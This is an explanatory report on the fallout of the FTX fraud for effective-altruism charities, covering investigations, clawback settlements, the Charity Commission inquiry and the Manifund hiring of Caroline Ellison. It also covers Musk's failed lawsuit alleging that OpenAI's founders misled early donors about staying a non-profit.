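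That December, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that any employee, trustee or leader of a sponsored project knew about the criminal fraud. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this in a comment under the announcement. He added that Ellison, Wang and Singh had all testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures kept the rest of the investigation's conclusions private because publishing them could expose people who had not agreed to it and could waive legal privilege.

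Mintz's published conclusion is a formal finding, and the trial testimony makes it more credible. But TIME had reported that nobody was accusing senior EA figures of a crime. A trustee could have heard in 2018 that Bankman-Fried lied to investors, done nothing and still been cleared by the test used in that conclusion. Robinson acknowledged in the announcement that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only concern".

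The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. He had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz feared it would influence other witnesses. As MacAskill remembers it, Mintz came close to saying it would resign if he published. Investigators often ask witnesses to stay quiet, but here the request meant that the community waited another year for MacAskill's account and never saw what the other witnesses had told Mintz.

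### The argument over a public investigation

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American charity in 2023 and explained why in April 2024. She alleged that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reforms or investigations after the fraud came out. She considered Mintz's work too narrow because it mainly concerned the charity's legal exposure, and she called for an outside investigation with public results. Kagan did not publish evidence for her allegations, but she had seen the board's response as a member.

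The July 2024 reviewer agreed with her, but thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader knew of the fraud or should have expected it. The review listed open questions, such as who had read the Slack message, whether CEA had really investigated Alameda, and what checks Beckstead had made before launching the Future Fund. The reviewer also doubted some claims of reform. Robinson had told the Washington Post that his organisation had replaced its board leadership as part of governance reforms, but Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking.

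In October 2024, Robinson set out the case against a further investigation. He acknowledged that trustees had left for various reasons, including burnout and disagreements with the board, but he doubted that an investigator would learn much beyond what courts and journalists had already uncovered. The people who knew more had legal and reputational reasons to stay silent. They would probably talk only if the investigator kept the details vague and withheld their names, which would leave sceptics unconvinced. Sceptics would also distrust an investigator from inside the community, while one from outside might misread it. Effective Ventures no longer stopped anyone from speaking, so people with something to say could publish it themselves.

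He is probably right that nobody could make reluctant witnesses talk. His argument is weaker where written records could answer the question. If CEA's trustees considered allegations against a colleague, they ought to have kept minutes, and CEA could publish the date, scope and outcome without identifying a complainant. Members of the Slack channel could check who replied to the warning. These steps would cost far less than $750,000. They would show whether the reported review took place, though not everything that was said in private conversations.

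Kagan's proposal has a problem with independence. She thought CEA would be a logical home for the investigation, and that people at Open Philanthropy might also be well placed to do it. But Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks supplied about 80% of CEA's budget in 2023, and Karnofsky, one of the three men named by TIME, was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when the article appeared. To be convincing, any investigation would need funding from someone other than Open Philanthropy. The criminal courts have not established what charities had heard about Bankman-Fried, because their task was to judge his conduct.

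### Could anyone have foreseen the fraud?

The 2018 complaints gave good reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's honesty, but they did not show that he would steal deposits. Alameda had no customers then, and a trading firm that keeps all of its own money in one pool may just have bad bookkeeping. The same habit becomes far more dangerous when the firm's owner opens an exchange and starts holding customers' money.

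Alameda's apparent success then discredited the people who had complained. One former employee, who had expected Alameda to collapse, wrote in March 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" after watching Bankman-Fried become a billionaire. This was an understandable mistake in reasoning. The profits were evidence against the forecast that the company would fail, but they had no bearing on whether he had misled investors or broken promises. Former staff who came back to FTX were also weaker character witnesses than MacAskill supposed. One of his readers pointed out that being close to FTX in 2022 meant being close to its money.

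Even people who were worried about FTX did not predict what happened. A commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that customers had a 10% chance each year of losing funds, through hackers or bad investments rather than fraud. They also advised against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund, and told someone that FTX was spending recklessly to support the price of its own token. That person later forgot most of it. By March 2022 the commenter had lowered the estimate to 5%, and they later lost some of their savings in the bankruptcy. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, estimated in March 2022 that FTX had a 1.3% chance of defaulting on customer funds within the year.

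EA's defenders often point out that professional investors missed the fraud too. FTX had raised about $2 billion from outsiders, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. In November 2022 Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist whose own work FTX may have partly funded, replied that EA had more to lose. A venture capital firm can absorb one failure because it makes many risky bets. But the Future Fund was probably EA's second-largest funder, charities were relying on its future payments, and the movement had lent Bankman-Fried its reputation. Others added that EA could have learned about the walkout at Alameda, whereas investors often rush into popular deals.

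EA should have looked harder, for the reasons Kaufman gives, but it might not have found anything, and Kaufman himself was unsure that more vetting would have prevented the theft. Some people with even more at stake missed the theft. FTX employees kept much of their savings on the exchange, and professional traders risked their businesses by leaving money there.

Bankman-Fried lied to investors who questioned him, so it would have been better to ask about things he could not easily fake. MacAskill now thinks it would have helped much more to know how badly FTX was run, with no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer, than to collect opinions of its founder. An audit offered less reassurance than it seemed to, because the auditors had not been hired to examine FTX's internal controls, according to an article quoted under *some comments on the recent ftx time article*.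 The former employee who wrote that post wants checks that run by default, even if nobody has noticed a warning sign and become nearly certain of it.

EA's leaders could have asked Bankman-Fried who kept customers' deposits separate from Alameda's money, and requested an outside accountant's report on that separation. They could not have forced him to comply. But given the 2018 complaints, they could have treated a refusal as a reason not to vouch for him to Musk or put FTX's name on a fund they ran.

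## What happened to the organisations that had taken FTX money?

When FTX went bankrupt, grantees still waiting for promised grants lost them, and those who had already received money learned that the bankruptcy estate could demand it back, even though Bankman-Fried had deceived them too. Other donors covered some of the lost grants. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered a fast way to get funding, and Nonlinear, a small organisation that helps start AI-safety projects, offered bridging grants of less than $10,000. The demands for repayment took years to resolve, and at least one is still in court.

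### How a clawback works

A company that cannot pay its debts is in effect spending its creditors' money, so American bankruptcy law lets its estate recover some of the payments the company made before it failed and share the proceeds among the creditors. This is called a clawback.

One kind of clawback recovers preferences, which are payments of existing debts shortly before bankruptcy that leave one creditor better off than the rest. If a failing company owes ten suppliers $100,000 each and pays only the owner's favourite, the estate can take that money back and divide it among all ten. The look-back period is 90 days, or a year if the recipient was an insider such as a director. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so its 90 days began on 13 August. Most grants are gifts, not payments of debt, so this rule posed little risk to charities.

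They had much more to fear from the rule on fraudulent transfers, which, despite its name, doesn't require any dishonesty by the recipient. The estate can recover a payment if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and got much less in return than it paid. Federal law covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can also use state laws, which generally reach back four years, in this case to November 2018.

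A recipient has a good defence if it acted in good faith and gave value for the money. A landlord who rented FTX an office at the market price could show both. A charity can usually show only good faith, because value here means something that benefits the company or its creditors, such as property, paid work or the cancellation of a debt. The estate can't sell a study of pandemic prevention to repay customers, however useful the study is to the world. Congress has protected some ordinary gifts to charities from individuals, but this is little help when the money came from a company. Anthropic was better placed than the charities because it had given shares to Alameda in return for the money.

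A hypothetical group of three researchers receives $400,000 from the Future Fund in April 2022 and spends $340,000 of it on salaries and rent by November. The grant did not repay a debt, so it is not a preference. But FTX's companies made it while they were insolvent, within two years of the bankruptcy, and received nothing in return. The estate can therefore claim the full $400,000, including the money already spent.

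The group cannot pay that, and a court judgment would probably close it. The estate would then collect $60,000 at best, after paying its own lawyers. If another donor offers $60,000 to keep the group open, the group can offer the estate $120,000, and both sides do better than they would in court. The donor's money funds no new research, though, because all of it goes to FTX's creditors. The researchers keep their salaries because they did the work they were paid for. If the group had passed $30,000 of the grant to a student club as a gift, the estate could pursue the club too.

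### What the grantees repaid

Effective Ventures (EV) made the largest known settlement of any AI-safety or EA charity. In December 2023 it announced that its two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 and the American charity about $22.5 million. EV was a fiscal sponsor, so it was the legal recipient of money meant for its projects. According to an EA Forum user who read the court filing, most of the American charity's share had been meant for CEA and Longview Philanthropy.

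EV also had to reassure donors, since few people want to give to a charity if their gift may end up with FTX's creditors. It promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement, which it funded with money that came from FTX or from unnamed donors who had agreed to this use. The American charity kept what Bankman-Fried's companies had given it in 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total by one reader's calculation. The estate would have had trouble recovering this money, because most of it was probably too old to reclaim and Alameda's insolvency would have been harder to prove for 2018 than for 2022.

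The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, returned all of its FTX money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, returned about $1.7 million of the roughly $4.2 million it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent perhaps another $600,000 on lawyers, according to Austin Chen, the head of Manifund, who was citing a post by Lightcone. The dispute therefore cost Lightcone over half of what it had received.

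Legal advice also slowed things down. One grantee whom the estate sued admitted on the EA Forum to leaving some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023, which looked like evasion to the estate. The grantee had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and practically all of them advised waiting until it was clearer whether the estate could settle.

Manifund's case is still open. Manifund grew out of Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In March 2022 Manifold applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to set up a charitable arm, according to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026). FTX's estate sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024, added Manifund to the suit in July 2025, and now demands at least $1,508,000. Chen has written that the Future Fund also provided seed funding for Manifold, which may explain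 the extra million. If so, Manifold has a better defence for that part, because seed investors normally get shares in return.

Chen maintains that the $500,000 was a grant for a programme in which successful traders chose which charities received donations. Over about two years Manifund distributed most of it, including roughly $61,000 to GiveWell, $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities. It offered the estate the remainder, but they have not settled. Manifund holds $6–8 million, most of it assigned to particular donors and projects. Chen put the unrestricted part at about $400,000, roughly a quarter of what the estate is demanding. He has considered a large personal donation to help end the case.

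The community never agreed on whether grantees should repay money before anyone sued them. Some forum users argued that if Bankman-Fried had stolen the money, his agreement with a grantee did not entitle the grantee to keep it. Others thought a group doing valuable work should keep whatever the law allowed. One grantee had no other income and was paying rent with the money. Another user distinguished between a researcher who had given up the chance to earn money elsewhere to work for her grant and a cancer charity that had spent a stolen $500,000 on cancer research, and so had only done what it existed to do.

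The argument for returning unspent money is hard to rebut, since the charity loses only a windfall and the customers had lost their savings. Returning spent money is more complicated because it has to come from someone else. Charities also had a practical reason to wait for the bankruptcy estate, since one that repaid money outside the proper legal process might have had to pay again.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

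EV's British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. At the time it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related companies. Two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also had roles at FTX's charities, and the other trustees excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy.

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its conclusions in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) on 22 May 2024. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they ran the charity, including their ties to funders and handling of conflicts of interest. It used legal powers to obtain documents from the trustees and outsiders, so its findings are more independent than those of Mintz, the law firm EV had hired.

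The Commission praised the trustees' handling of the FTX money. The trustees had kept the funds separate and asked the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, a consent that protects people who report that they may be handling the proceeds of crime. They took independent legal advice before settling with the estate. The Commission took no part in the settlement talks.

Its criticism concerned the years before the collapse. Because Beckstead and MacAskill had roles at both EV and the FTX Foundation, it was unclear at any given time which one they were acting for. EV's constitution had rules for managing conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise or report them. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. EV had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its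 income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

The Commission nevertheless found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It also found no misconduct or mismanagement, its terms for serious failures by trustees. It concluded that the trustees had tried to correct the weaknesses as early as they could. Both men left the board during the inquiry. The Commission also looked at how the trustees had handled a safeguarding incident that involved another former trustee and predated his appointment. It judged that they had investigated the incident properly but needed stronger safeguarding policies, and gave them formal advice in January 2024.

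These findings deserve weight, but they address only some of the questions FTX raised. The inquiry did not cover EV's American charity, which had received most of the money. The published report also does not discuss what the trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018 and 2019. And a charity that never asked its trustees to declare their interests will have kept few records that could reveal an unmanaged conflict.

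EV's British charity welcomed the report the same day. Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing" and quoted the conclusion that the trustees had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". It left out the first half of that sentence, which identified "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance. It also mentioned stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest but not the Commission's criticism of the old ones. None of this was false, and the full report was public, but a donor who read only the statement would have got a more favourable impression than the report gave.

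### The end of Effective Ventures as a shared home

When Robinson announced the settlement in December 2023, he also said EV would turn all its projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, into independent organisations, which he expected to take one to two years. He wrote that EV had helped projects start with less paperwork, but that the events of the past year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer. He didn't know whether EV would survive in some minimal legal form, but he didn't expect it to keep sponsoring many projects.

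Some readers suspected that the regulator had forced the break-up. Rob Gledhill, who ran the British charity, replied that the Commission had not encouraged it and that EV was not acting in anticipation of anything the Commission might do.

Under the old structure, EV's projects were legally parts of the same two charities, so a demand caused by one project's donor could threaten the money of all the others, as the clawback showed. Forum users added that projects with very different legal risks make poor partners. A fund that holds other people's donations needs to be cautious, while a team that handles complaints about misconduct has to take some legal risks. Part-time, unpaid trustees also had little chance of supervising so many projects, each with its own chief executive.

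Separation has drawbacks too. Each new charity needs trustees who understand accounts and law, and some who are not close friends of the staff. One commenter thought a small charity should have five trustees and a medium-sized one seven to nine, which would mean finding several hundred across the movement. If the same few people serve on all the boards, the charities will be legally separate but still depend on the judgement of one social circle.

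### "Carol" at Manifund

On 11 September 2026 Manifund disclosed that "Carol", who had spent two months helping its users and publishing work under that name, was Caroline Ellison. Ellison had headed Alameda and prepared its false balance sheets. According to Piancey, she was sentenced to two years in prison and released in January 2026. In August 2026 she received a five-year trading ban.

According to *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Chen liked Ellison's old blog and invited her to Manifest, a forecasting festival, where she asked about a job. She began a trial at Manifund on 13 July and became a full-time employee on 10 August. Her work included customer support, research on how to direct donations, and improvements to the funding platform.

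Chen gave personal and practical reasons. He felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had helped to finance Manifold, as well as the retreat that drew him into EA and the conference where he met his wife. He had also lost money when FTX collapsed, and he wrote that FTX had done wrong. But he believed in redemption, and Ellison had admitted her faults, helped the creditors and served her sentence. She was also good at the job. A tool she built to reconcile Manifund's records had found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

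He apologised for "our minor deception" in using the pseudonym and acknowledged that it compromised Manifund's commitment to transparency. He still thought it had been the right choice, because people often work under another name when their own is famous. Ellison repeated her apology for her actions at Alameda and said she understood why some people would not want to work with her. She had used another name because she did not want to have the job announced publicly and then lose it a month later.

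That is a fair reason for secrecy during the trial period, which ended on 10 August, but it does not explain the secrecy over the next month, when she already had the job. Chen's comparison with other famous people is also weak, because readers have little need to know a novelist's real name, whereas Manifund's donors had an obvious interest in knowing that someone convicted of fraud was working on the system that recorded their money. Nobody has shown that she misused the system or that any donor lost money. The harm was that for two months donors could not decide whether to accept the risk.

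Chen also admitted that a public pledge he made in connection with Ellison's blogging was "kind of a joke, and a bit of misdirection". He had told her about it beforehand, and they never intended her to take any money from him. He added that he sincerely liked her writing. If he made the pledge while she was working for him as Carol, he was both withholding her name and encouraging people to think of her as a blogger he admired from a distance.

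### The reaction

The response was mostly hostile. One reader of the announcement called the hire "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to damage other EA organisations. Another pointed out that many of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. This reader also argued that any competent person in the role should be able to find errors in a database. Chen replied that his debt to the Future Fund only explained why he was willing to consider someone so unpopular. He said he had hired her based on an interview, a trial and Manifund's need for staff.

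Robinson, by now head of CEA, made the fullest case against. He believed in second chances and had briefly managed grants for criminal justice reform. But he thought someone who had harmed a community should have to earn back its trust, and that moving from prison to a job with influence over charitable money within months was much too fast. A recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify someone from a finance job at CEA. He had led EV's American charity after the collapse, which had cost EA institutions tens of millions of dollars and taken years of work. He also objected that Chen and Ellison had made the decision by themselves when it affected everyone else's reputation.

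CEA said it would stop giving Manifund a platform "for the foreseeable future", for example through recruiting booths at its events. Robinson acknowledged that Manifund could still hire whom it liked, so the measure was narrower than the ban Toon (2026) described in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. Chen called CEA's actions entirely reasonable and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He also said that Manifund was a minor organisation that moved about $10 million a year, and that he had never expected people to treat the hire as EA's decision.

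The case for giving Ellison a second chance is stronger than some critics allowed. She pleaded guilty, gave evidence that helped to convict Bankman-Fried and served her sentence. People in her position have less reason to confess and cooperate if nobody will employ them afterwards. She may well understand better than most people how bad bookkeeping can hide a shortfall. Manifund also publishes its code, its finances and much of its data, and Chen invited sceptics to inspect Ellison's contributions.

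None of that required putting her close to donors' money so soon, or hiding her identity from them. Chen had been running Manifund alone, so her arrival made a staff of two. With so few people, it is hard to have one person record payments and another check them, however honest both are. The offer to let donors inspect her work came two months late. Until then, they knew her only as Carol and had no particular reason to look. Chen could have told donors who she was on the day she accepted the full-time job, or kept her away from the accounts until they had had time to respond.

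Piancey also pointed out that Ellison had joined Manifund while it was resisting a demand from FTX's creditors, people she had helped to defraud. This made Chen's talk of redemption harder for critics to accept, but it does not show that Manifund's legal defence is wrong, since Manifund gave most of the grant to charities before the dispute was over.

By 12 September Chen had written on X that this "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not. He later told a critic that he was open to a proposal for resolving the FTX claim if it let Ellison work with Manifund in a role the community accepted. He worried that many people would stay away even if Manifund repaid the full amount, and set up a poll to find out. He also said the arrangement would depend partly on Ellison's plans. A photo caption in Jacobin on 23 November still described her as a recent hire on Manifund's administrative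 staff, but neither she nor Chen appears to have said publicly whether she will stay.

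## Were OpenAI's early donors misled?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and its founders have since built it into a company worth about $852 billion. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of the charity's largest donors, accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of taking his charitable donations and using them to make themselves rich. In the Bankman-Fried case, by contrast, the donor deceived the people he funded.

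Musk's charge remains an allegation. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late, and it never considered whether anyone had misled him. The best evidence for him concerns a few months from September 2017, when Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted OpenAI to stay a non-profit while Brockman wrote privately that he wanted a for-profit company. By then Musk had made most of his donations, and over the next eighteen months Altman sent him the outline of the new plan.

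### What OpenAI told donors in 2015

Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. They agreed that a foundation should own whatever they built and use it for everyone's good.

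In its Delaware certificate of incorporation, OpenAI declared that its technology would benefit the public and that it was not organised for private gain. It also said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source technology is to publish its code for anyone to use. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" gave the founders wide discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to remove the words about open source, promising only to seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

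According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years in 2015 text messages. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" non-profit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

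OpenAI's early donors never signed a gift agreement. At a hearing in early 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that the relationship had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's launch statement said that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2025) told the court, in a motion to end the case before trial, that it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who gave money or took a job in 2016 because they expected the full billion was mistaken about the charity's finances, though an unkept pledge does not prove deceit. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers blamed Musk for the gap, arguing that he had promised $1 billion and never delivered it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

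Nothing that came out in the case shows that the founders were insincere about the non-profit in 2015. If they meant what they wrote, they did not deceive that year's donors, whatever they did later.

### What Musk gave

Musk gave about $38 million, more than a quarter of the donations OpenAI received up to 2020. He paid $5 million every three months from 2016 into 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Some accounts put his total at $44 million or $45 million, but the court used $38 million.

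Musk donated to OpenAI indirectly. At first he gave to YC.org, a charity that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still recommend which charities receive it.

### The assurances of 2017

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost far more than donors could supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, and they quarrelled with Musk over whether he would have "unilateral control" of it. On 20 September Musk emailed them to say that they should either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to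 create a startup".

Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it too. In November Brockman and Sutskever presented Musk with ideas for raising more donations.

Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained and call a diary. In September he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. After a meeting on 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk would say, "correctly", that they had not been honest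 with him. He also wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In January 2018 he still told Musk that OpenAI would do its best to remain a non-profit.

These notes are the strongest evidence in the case, because Brockman wrote them at the time, for himself, and they count against him. Under California law, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has made a false statement of fact. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could conclude from the notes that Brockman meant to deceive.

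Brockman's notes can also be read more charitably. He wrote that he did not want to claim a commitment he might not keep. Under this reading, he was trying to avoid lying, and a promise to do one's best is weaker than a promise to succeed. He was one of several founders who kept changing their minds, and his notes are better evidence of his own intentions than of Altman's. But both men had already reassured Musk in September, and Brockman knew that Musk was relying on that reassurance. If Brockman had since decided that it was no longer true, he should have corrected it.

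The timing limits how much money the assurances could have secured. Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts in 2017, and after he left the board in February 2018 he paid just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. Even if Altman and Brockman lied to him in autumn 2017, he had already given about $27 million or $28 million. But with a frank answer, he might have bargained for written conditions, or put his money and attention into a rival laboratory years earlier than he did.

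### From charity to company

Musk had suggested that Tesla, his car company, could serve as OpenAI's "cash cow", and he left the board after the others declined to attach OpenAI to it. This is awkward for his case because Tesla is a for-profit company. Musk's side can point out that in the same discussions he insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

A few weeks after Musk resigned from OpenAI's board, Altman told Microsoft about a planned "new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He said he could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that its staff could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk, at least, soon learned the outline of the plans.

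| Date | What OpenAI did | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Drafted terms for a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP | Received the draft from Altman and did not reply |
| March 2019 | Announced OpenAI LP | Received a draft of the announcement, then asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Took $1 billion from Microsoft, which could earn up to $20 billion in return | The companies announced the investment publicly |
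| September 2020 | Licensed its language model GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft | Made his last payment, and wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| January 2023 | Agreed to take another $10 billion from Microsoft | Says this deal made him realise what had happened |
| October 2025 | Turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation | Was already suing |

OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company. The charity controlled it, investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. In March 2019 Altman told Musk that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". The cap was above $250 billion, and OpenAI was moving all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property out of the charity. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact.

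Altman's description comes close to a half-truth. He may well have given investors exactly that warning, but nobody reading it would guess that the charity would have to wait until other people had received a quarter of a trillion dollars in profits. But Musk had the term sheet for more than six months and asked no questions about it. He had donated $38 million and could have afforded a lawyer to read its roughly nine or ten pages.

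There is much less evidence about the other donors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's founding donors, co-led the first investment in the subsidiary, so he almost certainly knew about it. Open Philanthropy, which made a large grant in 2017, had a representative on the board. Smaller donors had to rely on public announcements, and none has brought a lawsuit that would show what they understood.

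Musk's strongest point about motive is how much the founders gained. Brockman revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers said Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the energy firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Large gains are compatible with an honest change of plan, but hard to reconcile with a charity not organised for private gain.

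### What the law requires of a charity that accepts a gift

Suppose a woman gives a hospital $1 million to use as it likes. The hospital must spend the money on charitable work, but she has no special claim over how it does so. If she gives the money for research into one disease and the hospital accepts those terms, the law may treat the hospital as holding it in a charitable trust, and she can object if the hospital spends it on a car park. A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who showed that she intended to create a trust. In one California case, a donor endowed a university chair in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. The university took the money but failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

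OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were unrestricted. Its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations, and it had not mentioned any agreement with him when it applied for tax-exempt status in 2016. Musk testified before trial that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a non-profit. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She therefore refused to halt the restructuring. In January 2026 she left the question for trial, reasoning that a donor's purpose can be specific even when it matches the charity's mission.

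Musk's gifts were certainly charitable, but there is little evidence that he attached conditions to them. His 2015 message about governance shows that he cared about OpenAI's direction, and a careful donor with that worry would have written the conditions down. The donor of the university chair even named the institution that should receive the money if the first one failed.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving through intermediaries, which legally owned the money once they received it. The judge disagreed. Nobody had identified a gift that the intermediaries failed to pass on as he advised, and she thought OpenAI's rule would leave a great many charitable gifts without anyone to enforce them. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but it is relevant to AI-safety donors, who often give through similar funds.

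Musk's other claim at trial was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when it would be unfair to do so. It doesn't require a lie. For example, if a donor paid the rent for a free clinic and the director turned it into a private practice years later and kept the profits, the donor might have a claim even if the director had been sincere at the start.

Both kinds of claim have a limitation period, a deadline for going to court. For concealed wrongs, the period generally starts when the victim discovers the facts or should have discovered them. Musk had three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. He dropped a state court case in June 2024 and filed his federal case that August. He therefore needed to show that he could not reasonably have known the facts before August 2021 for breach of trust, and before August 2022 for unjust enrichment.

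### The trial

Musk originally brought 26 claims. By April 2026 only four against OpenAI were left, two of them for fraud, and he dropped both fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial began. Only the fraud claims would have required Musk to prove that Altman or Brockman deceived him. Jurors could have found for him on the two remaining claims, breach of trust and unjust enrichment, without deciding that anyone had lied.

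Musk asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable work rather than to himself, remove Altman from the board, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that he had changed his demands at the last minute as part of a "coordinated PR campaign".

The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California. Musk was the first witness and testified over three days. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jurors, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He said he had waited to sue because he believed Altman's reassurances, and that thinking someone might steal your car is different from the theft itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. His lawyers argued that he understood what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal.

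OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever. They said that Musk knew this, had wanted control, and was now trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, the company he launched in 2023. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He also felt that Musk had broken promises, "abandoned us" and put OpenAI in a very difficult position by withdrawing his money.

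Former board members told jurors why they had fired Altman in 2023, a separate dispute about his candour. Jurors heard very little about the dangers of AI, because Gonzalez Rogers kept telling both sides that the trial was about something else. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

xAI gives Musk an obvious reason to want OpenAI weakened. It has no bearing on what Brockman told him in 2017, and a man can have both a selfish motive for suing and a good complaint.

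Musk's main difficulty was that his two arguments conflicted. He relied on evidence that Altman and Brockman were already planning a for-profit company in 2017 to show that he had been wronged, but to get past the deadline he had to show that he had not noticed. He had testified before trial that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017. In September 2020, eleven months before the earlier of the two cut-off dates, he had publicly described OpenAI's deal with Microsoft as "the opposite of open". His lawyers answered that OpenAI had changed in small steps and disclosed as little as it could at each one. This argument has some merit, but by September 2020 he had seen enough of those steps to complain about them publicly.

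### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims came too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision herself. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, along with one accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach the trust. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion.

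The verdict concerns when Musk knew, or should have known, the facts behind his claims. Like any dismissal for lateness, it leaves open whether Altman and Brockman deceived him. The court also never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

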